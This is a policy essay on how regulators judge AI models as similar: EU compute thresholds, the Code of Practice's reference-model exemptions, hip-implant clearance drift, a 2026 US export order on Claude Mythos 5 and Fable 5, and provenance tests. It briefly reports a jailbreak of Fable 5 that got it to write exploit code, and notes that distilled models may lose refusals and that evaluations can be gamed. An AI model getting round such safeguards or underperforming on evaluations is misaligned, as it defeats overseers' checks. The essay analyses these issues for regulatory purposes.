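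Conversely, the compute threshold can miss efficient models. A model that matches the most advanced models has high-impact capabilities under the Act even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations, and its developer has the extra duties. But according to the guidelines, only training compute can trigger the duty to notify for now, so the Commission might have to find the model itself. Training DeepSeek's V3, for example, took only a third of the threshold compute. If the Act's duties had already applied, DeepSeek would have had to decide whether results "comparable" to those of the leading closed models meant that V3 matched them.

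The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks by delegated act, a regulation it adopts itself but the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt" such acts to keep up with technology. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* described an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were about to cross the threshold. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one.

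A higher threshold would spare the developers of ordinary models from having to notify the Commission and argue for an exemption from the extra duties. It would also miss more of the models that the Act is mainly about. With a threshold of 10^26, Anthropic wouldn't have had to notify the Commission about the frontier Claude models it trained with less compute, though the extra duties would still have applied to them. Adding a benchmark test to the compute threshold would solve this more directly, but developers would find it harder to tell before training whether they had to notify. The legislators seem to have expected that difficulty, since they acknowledged in Recital 111 that people may understand a model's capabilities better once it is on the market.

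### A safe model as the reference

European developers can also use a comparison to reduce their duties. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model faces lighter checks.

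The comparison is separate for each systemic risk. The Code always requires developers to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model could therefore be similar to its reference for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. This avoids having to combine strong coding and weak security work into one judgement of similarity.

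| Duty | Ordinary model in the regulated group | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by independent experts before release | Required if the developer can find qualified experts | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for independent experts after release | Required | Not required for that risk |
| Safety report update every six months | Generally required for the developer's most capable models | Not required if the model is similar for every identified risk |
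| Public summary of the safety report | Required where it would help assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The developer must still test the new model, give the AI Office a safety report and report serious incidents. The safety report must explain why both the reference model and the new model meet the Code's conditions.

To serve as a reference, a model must have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its safety report. Models that were on the market before the Code's publication can qualify without that assessment. In either case, there must be no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The developer making the comparison must know enough about the reference's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Under the Code, it counts as knowing enough if it made the reference itself or has all the information needed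 for a full assessment, including the parameters. A company can't see enough of a competitor's closed model, so it will usually have to use one of its own.

The developer then needs evidence that the new model is similar. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on every relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error, though the developer may disregard "minor increases" in capability that don't materially increase the risk. The two models must have no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. The developer has to allow a wide enough safety margin for gaps in its information and for measurement errors.

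The most natural use is for a smaller version of a company's best model. Suppose a company pays outside experts to test its best model for cyberattack risks, then distils it into a smaller one that scores lower on every relevant test. Repeating the full evaluation would probably reveal little, provided the smaller model's safeguards are at least as good. The safeguards matter because distillation may copy a model's skills without fully copying its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and a capability benchmark wouldn't detect that loss.

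The incentives are the reverse of those in the drug and chip cases. A spice seller wanted a new compound to look different from JWH-018, whereas an AI developer wants its new model to look like the safe one. The developer might therefore choose easy benchmarks or make too little effort to bring out the new model's full abilities. The Code requires developers to use up-to-date tests and put real effort into them, but the developer still chooses the reference and makes the first judgement.

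If a reference model stops qualifying as safe, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete all the checks it skipped. The developer's model can apparently stay on sale during those months, though other parts of the Code may require the developer to act sooner. For example, a serious incident involving a similar model can be a reason to update the safety report, and the Code defines "similar model" to include safe reference models.

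The Code also drops the duty to protect a model's parameters from theft if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. Thieves would gain little from stealing such a model because they could download a better one. This reference also changes over time, so the exemption covers more models as open-weight models improve.

### How equivalence drifted in hip implants

American regulators have approved medical devices by comparing them with earlier ones for fifty years. Under a procedure known as 510(k), after a section of the federal food and drug law, a manufacturer can sell many devices by showing that each is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The manufacturer doesn't have to prove directly that the new device is safe and effective. Both devices must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the differences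 raise no new kinds of safety question and the evidence shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

The procedure dates from 1976, and the first predicates were devices already on sale that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never assessed. A device that the FDA clears can then serve as the predicate for another. The Supreme Court observed in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the agency spent an average of 20 hours on each review under this procedure, compared with 1,200 hours for a full review of a high-risk device.

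In the mid-2000s the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a hip implant from the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy, without requiring a clinical trial. The implant had a large metal ball that moved inside a metal cup. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2013), Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced its predicates back through more than five decades and found 95 devices, including 52 different cup components. Surgeons had largely given up some of the early metal-on-metal hips because too many failed.

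DePuy recalled the ASR XL and a related implant in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide. In British data, about 13 per cent of ASR XL patients had needed another operation within five years. The British benchmark at the time was no more than 10 per cent within ten years.

This can happen without any large step. Suppose the first device fails in 5 per cent of patients within five years, and reviewers accept each new device if its failure rate is no more than a tenth higher than its predicate's. The second device could then fail in 5.5 per cent of patients and the third in 6.05 per cent. After ten such steps the rate could reach 5 × 1.1^10, or about 13 per cent, which is more than two and a half times the first device's rate. This example is hypothetical, and the real ASR XL's history is harder to summarise in one number because the device combined features from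 several lines of devices.

US law also does little about a predicate that turns out to be flawed. The FDA can't clear a new device by comparing it with one that the agency has removed from the market or that a court has found to break certain rules. But a manufacturer's voluntary recall doesn't automatically disqualify a predicate, and devices cleared earlier by comparison with it can stay on sale. Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen sling, a mesh implant for incontinence, in 1999. Johnson & Johnson had already won clearance for its own sling by comparison with ProteGen, and that sling became a predicate for others.

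### Could the same happen under the Code?

Like the device system, the Code accepts older models as references without a full assessment. The cut-off date was 10 July 2025 for the Code and 1976 for devices. This matters less for AI than it did for hip implants, because few developers in 2026 would want to release a flagship no more capable than a model from early 2025. But a cheap new model could skip outside testing by being compared with an old model that never had any.

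The Code makes drift possible because it allows minor increases in capability over the reference model. The exemption in California's SB 1047 would have prevented drift by requiring each model to be no more capable than its reference. If a developer following the Code treats a gain of one percentage point on a test of hacking skill as minor, and compares each release with the previous one, then after 15 more releases the latest model could score 15 points higher than the first. Outside experts might never have tested any of the later models for that risk.

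The Code probably doesn't allow such a chain, but it isn't explicit. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed "the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". If a similarly safe model loses its reference, its developer must complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process. This implies that a model that used the lighter route hasn't completed the process, so it can't be a reference for another model. A developer could argue, however, that its model completed every step the Code required of it, including an internal assessment and a report to the AI Office.

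The AI Office could settle this by requiring developers to compare each new model with the last fully tested model rather than the previous release. Developers could still use the lighter route for many models, but they would have to bring in outside experts again once small increases added up to a material difference from the fully tested one.

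## The 2026 US export order on Claude Mythos and Fable

A government has so far restricted AI models by name only once, in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the department withdrew the order after 18 days. The published wording named those two models and didn't mention similar ones. Questions about similarity still came up, because Mythos and Fable were almost the same model and rivals' models could do some of the things that had worried officials.

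### Launch, shutdown and return

Anthropic launched both models on 9 June. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model" with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations for hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation. If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead. Mythos 5 came without the hacking safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

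Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, meaning a way past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He considered the jailbreak serious enough to help someone operate a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, that the flaws were minor, and that the government had known about them before Fable's release.

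Late on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing the licence requirement. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. It thought a narrow jailbreak was a poor reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

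Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using it, since they could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

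Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had by then trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised to let government officials test future models before release if they advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that nobody had explained which of the changes or promises persuaded the department.

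### Two legal grounds

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which the department had also used against Nvidia's chips in 2022. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal powers he cited. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation on military intelligence, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that he saw such a risk here, according to a Reuters report on the letter carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

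The second power fits the order poorly because it concerns particular countries, whereas the order required a licence for every foreign national, whether a Canadian accountant or a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave officials some factual basis for their fear, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement on that basis.

It's also unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities, of which the model's weights are the most natural because they are technology that someone could copy and take abroad. But the weights never left Anthropic's servers when a customer used the model. A control on them would have affected only the company's foreign employees, perhaps including some of the researchers it needed to fix the jailbreak.

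The second candidate is the model's answers. Export rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify if the attack software is itself controlled. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which the two sides disputed. The letter also didn't identify any controlled item that the models would help someone make or use.

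The third candidate is access itself, which the order seems to have restricted. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, however, the department did not treat the remote use of cloud software as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

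The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory with access could distil the model, so access might gradually amount to a transfer. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would work, because of how the rules treat ordinary software. They restrict showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, which people write and read, but not its object code, which a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code. If that possibility doesn't count as releasing the source code, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count as releasing the model.

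No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued the government in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company argued that the order went beyond the export control statute and that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which a related law on emergency economic powers protects from this kind of restriction.

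The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the company dropped the case, so *Legion LegalTech v. United States* set no precedent. A developer that receives a similar letter will have to argue the same question from the beginning. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of the firm's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency could shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

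### Mythos and Fable as one model or two

If the letter had named only Mythos 5, Anthropic could have argued that Fable 5 was a separate product with its own name, customers and safety systems. The government could have replied by citing Anthropic's launch announcement, where the company described the two as one underlying model. Anthropic also reported there that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions never triggered a classifier, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos.

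In the remaining sessions they were very different. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress, while Mythos was the strongest model the company had tested. A regulator would therefore treat them as one model if it compared their underlying abilities, but as two if it compared what customers could get from them. The European Commission ignores safeguards when it decides whether a model belongs in its regulated group, so it would presumably count Fable's abilities as equal to those of Mythos. But the EU's Code of Practice includes safeguards in its test of whether one model is as safe as another, so Anthropic couldn't use Fable's good record to show that Mythos is safe.

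Lutnick avoided the problem by naming both Mythos and Fable, but people still differed on whether they were one model or two. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) follows both names with the singular "Model" in its subject line, and its first paragraph describes the order as an action on "a single AI model". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* called Fable "a weaker version of Mythos", which accurately describes the product but not the underlying model.

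Outsiders can't be sure that Mythos and Fable have identical weights. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said Fable had been "retrained to specifically refuse" offensive work in the Tech Policy Press interview *Alex Stamos on why the US should lift its Fable and Mythos export ban*. By his account, Fable is a fine-tuned variant of Mythos with slightly different weights. Anthropic's launch announcement suggests that both use the same weights with different filters. But its later post on Fable's return listed training the model to decline dangerous requests among its safety mechanisms, which is consistent with either account. A court applying a rule about derived models would need the training records to determine whether the weights differ.

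Anthropic also used the names loosely. It planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the hacking safeguards still on. It called this version Fable 5 in one passage of the launch announcement and Mythos 5 in another. The inconsistency made no difference while the order restricted both models. But between 26 and 30 June, Anthropic could give the foreign employees of approved organisations access to Mythos without a licence, while it still needed one to give any foreign national access to Fable. If the programme had been running by then, a foreign biologist's right to use this version might have depended on which name the department used.

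The order also raises the question of whether a model stays the same when its safeguards change. The version of Fable 5 that returned in July had a new classifier, and it passed some routine coding work to Opus 4.8 that the June version would have done itself. Lutnick treated it as the same model, though customers might reasonably have called it a different product. He lifted the control on Fable 5 instead of announcing that the revised version had fallen outside it. That seems sensible, because if every new filter legally created a new model, a developer could escape an order by changing a setting.

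### Versions that the order didn't name

The letter of 12 June applied to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". The published wording did not extend it to successors or equivalents, so on a plain reading, a retrained model called Mythos 5.1 would have been outside the order. By contrast, the department's earlier restrictions on the A100 and H20 chips also covered equivalents.

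Anthropic would have been unwise to try this. Lutnick had imposed the first order three days after launch and could have sent a second just as quickly. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he also wrote in his letter of 26 June that he could adjust the scope of the licence requirements if circumstances changed. The prospect of another letter had much of the effect that the words "and anything similar" would have had in a statute. It gave Anthropic a strong reason to stay away from the limit, though the company could not tell from it where the limit was.

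Lutnick used looser wording when he ended the controls. On 30 June he announced that exports "of the Mythos or Fable models" no longer needed a licence. He left out the number 5, so the phrase could cover every past and future model in both families. This did no harm, because the restriction he was lifting had only ever covered two models. In an order imposing a restriction, the same phrase would have left Anthropic unsure whether later versions were covered.

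The clearest gap in the order was Claude Mythos Preview, an older model that Anthropic had given to Glasswing partners in April. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it told them the new model would be "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview for most purposes. After the order came, Anthropic announced that access to all its other models would continue, which on its face includes Mythos Preview. If so, the government required a licence for Mythos 5 but not for a nearly equal model from the same company.

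One explanation is that officials were reacting to Fable, which anyone could use, and added Mythos 5 because it was the same underlying model. Mythos Preview was only ever available to a small group. This explanation would fit with approved users regaining access to Mythos 5 early, but nobody in the department has confirmed it.

### Were rival models as good at hacking?

Two days after the shutdown, Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order, and nearly 150 security specialists eventually signed it. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes the letter's main factual claim, which is that models like Mythos have real skill at discovering software flaws and turning them into attacks, but are "not uniquely good" at it. The signatories added that Amazon's jailbreak had only enabled secure code review, which is checking software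 for weaknesses so they can be fixed. They argued that the order would mostly hurt defenders, because attackers probably already had models that were nearly as strong. Stamos told Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research.

Anthropic's tests support the claim about Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws that Fable had found. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, could also write the code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but another laboratory could easily check it because most of the models were commercially available.

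The evidence on more difficult hacking is less favourable to the letter. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, so GPT-5.5 was clearly in the same range. But according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, a newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete all of AISI's simulated attacks. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could break into poorly defended systems. It was still planning simulations with active monitoring and defenders who respond to an attack, so its results can't show how much better Mythos would be against a well-run bank.

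Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published the day before the order, reviewed the public evidence. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. Epoch separated two skills the open letter had grouped together. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and well ahead of GPT-5.5, at writing exploits, which turn a known flaw into a working attack. It couldn't tell how much Mythos had improved on earlier models at finding flaws. Glasswing members had reported a great many new flaws, but they had also spent far more money looking for them.

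| Ability compared | How other models did |
|---|---|
| Finding the flaws in Amazon's report | At least three others matched Fable 5, including one from OpenAI and one from China (Anthropic) |
| Showing how to exploit one of those flaws | Every model tested matched Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
| Completing simulated attacks on poorly defended networks | GPT-5.5 was also far above the earlier trend, but a Mythos Preview version was first to finish every simulation (AISI) |
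| Writing exploits in general | GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview (Epoch AI) |

The letter's phrase "not uniquely good" is therefore about right for finding flaws and probably wrong for exploiting them. In its 30 June post, Anthropic contradicted the letter by describing Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. It made no such claim for Fable 5, because of that model's safeguards. The independent results are all for Mythos Preview, but they are a reasonable guide to Mythos 5 because Epoch found only modest improvement between the two models on hacking benchmarks.

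The table also shows that if the order had covered "similar" models, its reach would have depended heavily on its wording. A rule based on the behaviour in Amazon's report would have covered nearly every model on the market, down to Haiku. Anthropic warned that applying such a standard to everyone would stop all new releases from the leading companies. A rule based on writing exploits might have covered only Mythos, plus Fable if officials ignored its safeguards.

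### Why the order named only Anthropic

A jailbreak of Fable prompted the order, so Mythos's skill at writing exploits doesn't explain it, even if Mythos was the best model at that task. Anthropic pointed out that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If officials wanted to keep this kind of help from foreign intelligence services, they had at least as much reason to restrict GPT-5.5.

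Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found no clear reason for singling out Anthropic, and mentioned speculation that the government was targeting the company. The Pentagon had named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order on social media. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

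A less hostile explanation is that Amazon had given officials a report about Fable, and they had no equivalent report about anyone else. On Sacks's account, they had also asked Anthropic to act first. Both explanations are possible, and it is hard to choose between them because an is-informed letter goes to one company and doesn't have to explain why others didn't receive one. The letter gave Anthropic clear notice because it named the models. But the vagueness doctrine is also meant to prevent arbitrary enforcement, and naming a product doesn't show that officials would treat a similar product the same way.

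The government was soon similarly cautious about a comparable model, but did not send a letter. On 26 June, the day the government allowed Mythos 5 to return, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 but limited access to it at the government's request. The announcement, quoted by Mayer Brown, described the first users as a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI presented the limit as a short-term step towards a wider release. According to Axios, it also complained that government reviews of this sort were not sustainable.

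For the four days until Lutnick withdrew the controls, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered their strongest model only to a limited group that the government knew about. Anthropic did so under a legal order, and OpenAI because it had agreed to a request. The informal route is quicker and less damaging for the developer, but it gives outsiders no legal text to examine or dispute. Legion could sue over the Anthropic order, whereas a customer outside OpenAI's group of partners had no licence requirement to challenge.

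### The Diffusion Rule's comparison with open-weight models

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a general Commerce Department rule for AI models that used a comparison. Besides limiting chip exports, the rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one.

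The second exemption rests on the same reasoning as the EU Code's exemption from protecting weights against theft. Requiring a licence for a model that is worse than a freely available one burdens the developer and protects nobody. As open-weight models improved, closed models would have left the regulated group because they were no longer scarce. That is a better reason than the one in the EU's definition, under which a model might leave because its closed rivals got stronger.

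An open-weight reference also helps in a dispute, because both sides can test it. Two problems would have remained. "Less powerful" is ambiguous when one model is weaker than another overall but better at hacking. And whoever published the strongest open model would have set the reference, so a Chinese laboratory could have unintentionally freed American companies from a licensing requirement by publishing a model's weights.

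In June 2026, this approach would have focused on what foreigners could already get elsewhere. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, found the same flaws as Fable, so on the evidence in Amazon's report alone, the case for restricting Fable would have been weak. The case for restricting Mythos would have been much stronger, because no open-weight model seems to have come close to it at writing exploits.

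In May 2025, before companies had to comply with the rule's main requirements, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation". The rule would have added a category for model weights to the public list of controlled items. Harvard Law Review explains that without this category, the department had no ready-made way to restrict Mythos a year later except by letter. Mayer Brown suggested that once officials had worked out which technical properties worried them, they could publish those properties in a holding category that the export rules keep for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know the limit.

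### Executive Order 14409 and its secret threshold

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for developers of the strongest models to work with the government before release. It also gave federal agencies until August to create a formal method for assessing models' hacking abilities. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing, and criticises the administration for turning to export controls so soon afterwards.

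The process applies to "covered frontier models", whose threshold is classified. The test used in practice is reportedly whether a model has "state-of-the-art" capability, with no definition of the phrase. Open models are reportedly outside the process.

There are legitimate reasons to keep such a threshold secret. If it depends on hacking ability, it is probably based on the results of particular tests, and publishing them would show foreign governments which attacks American agencies fear and how well the agencies can measure them. Developers could also train a model to score just under a published limit, much as Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall just under export limits.

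A secret threshold is also harder to obey, because a developer that doesn't know it can't plan for it, and smaller companies may have nobody with the security clearance to ask. The secrecy matters less while the process is voluntary, because a developer that guesses wrong breaks no law. But other developers may not feel free to decline a request, since Sacks described the Anthropic order as a last resort after the company had turned one down.

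A classified threshold hurts outsiders more than developers, because outsiders can't check whether officials treat two similar models alike, which was the main complaint about the Anthropic order. Just Security had asked the Commerce Department to publish guidance on the threat it saw and on whether other models might face the same restrictions, and a classified threshold can't provide that. Officials could at least publish the names of the models they had found to be covered, as the European Commission must, without revealing how they decided.

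The phrase "state-of-the-art" raises the same difficulties as the EU's "most advanced" models. Leaving out open models adds another problem. The Diffusion Rule also exempted them, but it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one as well. If the new process has no matching exemption, a closed model could be subject to review while a stronger open model is not. Government review before release would arguably be more useful for that open model than for Fable, because its developer can't withdraw it after people have downloaded it, whereas Anthropic switched Fable off within hours.

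### The White House Accord

The administration's next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord does not compare models. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, not only for machines far beyond human ability. An executive order issued the same day as the accord told federal agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition of AI.

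In early December, according to Reuters, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These commitments apply to the companies that have agreed to them. Anthropic and OpenAI are both on the list, so nobody has to decide whether Fable is the same model as Mythos, or whether GPT-5.6 resembles either. A company on the list can't escape its commitments by renaming or redesigning a model, but other companies can avoid them by not signing, and they don't cover a new developer that hasn't signed, even if its model is equally dangerous. Auditors will also have to decide which of a company's models to examine most closely, because the deadlines announced so far don't settle that.

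## How the similarity of two AI models can be measured

Officials and security specialists argued in June 2026 about how closely other models matched Mythos, but they had no agreed way to measure it. Chemists have long had one for molecules, the Tanimoto score. Software lists the small structural features of each molecule, such as a ring of six carbons or a nitrogen attached to a carbon. If one molecule has *a* features, the other has *b*, and they have *c* in common, the score is:

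T = c / (a + b − c)

The divisor counts every feature that appears in at least one of the molecules, so T ranges from 0, when the molecules share no features, to 1, when their feature lists are identical. If one molecule has 40 features, the other has 44 and they share 30, T is 30 / (40 + 44 − 30), or about 0.56.

### Why courts have no cut-off for molecules

The score depends on what the software counts as a feature. For example, GHB can be compared with 1,4-butanediol, the industrial solvent that American judges disagreed about. If the features are pairs of joined atoms, ignoring hydrogen, the solvent has two kinds, carbon joined to carbon and carbon joined to oxygen. GHB has both of those and a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen, so T is 2/3, or 0.67. If the features are runs of three atoms, the solvent still has two kinds, but GHB has those two and two others, so T falls to 0.5. With a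 cut-off of 0.6, the solvent would be an analogue under the first method but legal under the second.

Researchers have applied these scores to designer drugs with some success. One team compared 169 synthetic cannabinoids and 288 stimulants with the drugs that standard antibody tests are built to detect, and the scores separated the compounds that set off a test from those that didn't. But the team had a definite purpose, which was to predict whether an antibody would react, and it could check the scores against test results. Antibodies also respond mostly to shape. When more than 200 research chemists in Sydney judged whether six pairs of molecules were structurally similar, without any such purpose, their answers only partly matched the Tanimoto scores.

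Companies that sell software for comparing chemicals disagree about how much subjectivity it removes. Scitegrity maintains in *Lists of controlled drugs and analogues* that mathematically comparing digital fingerprints removes much of it, while Certara (2025) calls chemical similarity "subjective and difficult to quantify". Both can be right, because software makes the calculation repeatable but somebody still has to choose the features, their weights and the cut-off.

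A cut-off for similarity scores would spare jurors from weighing the testimony of rival chemists, which is a large part of Brisson's complaint in *Ending the Creation of “Legal” Synthetic Drugs* (2020). No American court has adopted one, because Congress didn't write one and the jury decides whether structures are similar. An expert can offer a score as evidence, but the other side's expert can offer a different score for the same pair of molecules. A published cut-off would also help chemists evade the law, because they could lower a drug's score by swapping in a bulky group that the receptor tolerates. Similarity measures for AI models have the same weaknesses, though some have a much better statistical basis.

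### Whether one model descends from another

A model's weights start as random numbers, so two companies that separately train models of identical design end up with different weights. Fine-tuning, however, usually changes a model's weights only slightly. An expert who has both sets of weights can therefore look for signs of copying by checking whether they correlate. Someone could disguise a copy by reordering its internal units, which doesn't change its answers, but the expert can match up the units before comparing the weights.

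Most disputes would involve at least one closed model, so researchers have developed tests that need only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which the tester gives random prompts to the suspect model, the reference model and a group of unrelated models, then counts how often their outputs agree. Even unrelated models sometimes agree, because some sentences have an obvious next word. The tester uses the unrelated models to estimate how much agreement to expect by coincidence, then calculates whether the suspect agrees with the reference significantly more than that.

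The researchers tried this on more than 600 models and found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived ones. Of the models that the test flagged, 90 to 95 per cent were derived. Those are good results, but the largest models had only four billion parameters, and the 90 to 95 per cent figure depends on how many derived models are in the sample. Suppose a test flags 85 per cent of derived models and 5 per cent of unrelated ones. If 500 of 1,000 models are derived, it flags 425 of them and 25 unrelated models. If only 20 of the 1,000 are derived, it flags 17 of them and 49 unrelated models. A regulator could sensibly use the test on a company it already had reason to suspect, but not to search the whole market.

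*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers stronger evidence, based on the order of training examples. Models retain recent training examples better than early ones, and developers normally shuffle the examples into a random order. If a suspect model tends to retain examples better the later they came in the reference model's training, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. This holds even if both companies used the same public text, because an independent developer would have shuffled it differently. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of fairly small open models, the probability of such a strong match by chance was about one in 100 million or lower in all but six cases.

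That would persuade a jury more than testimony from two chemists who disagree about what makes structures similar. But the tester needs to know the order in which the reference model saw its training data, and only its developer is likely to have that record. A court might have to order Anthropic to produce the records for Mythos before anyone could test a rival's model against it.

A third method, *Stemma* (2026), uses the reference model's predictions to build questions meant to identify it, then examines only the text of the suspect model's replies. It is designed to recognise the same underlying model in different products, as with Mythos and Fable. It assumes that nobody has altered the suspect to detect the questions or change the replies, which is a large assumption in a dispute with penalties. Ordinary safeguards might also interfere. For instance, Fable's classifiers might have passed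 a strange enough question to Opus 4.8.

Distillation, which trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, weakens tests of descent more than any other design change. The new model starts from its own random weights and needn't see any of the stronger model's training data, so the weights may not match and there may be no trace of the stronger model's training order. The new model's answers may still resemble the stronger model's, but the company can reduce the resemblance by rewriting the training answers or mixing in answers from several models.

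The best way to detect distillation is to look at records instead of the finished model. The stronger model's developer can search its logs for accounts that sent huge numbers of questions, and it can plant rare phrases in its answers and check whether they appear in a competitor's model. The law can also require developers to record where their training data came from, and let a court draw conclusions from missing records. A company that distilled through many small accounts and kept no honest records might still escape.

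### Whether two models make the same mistakes

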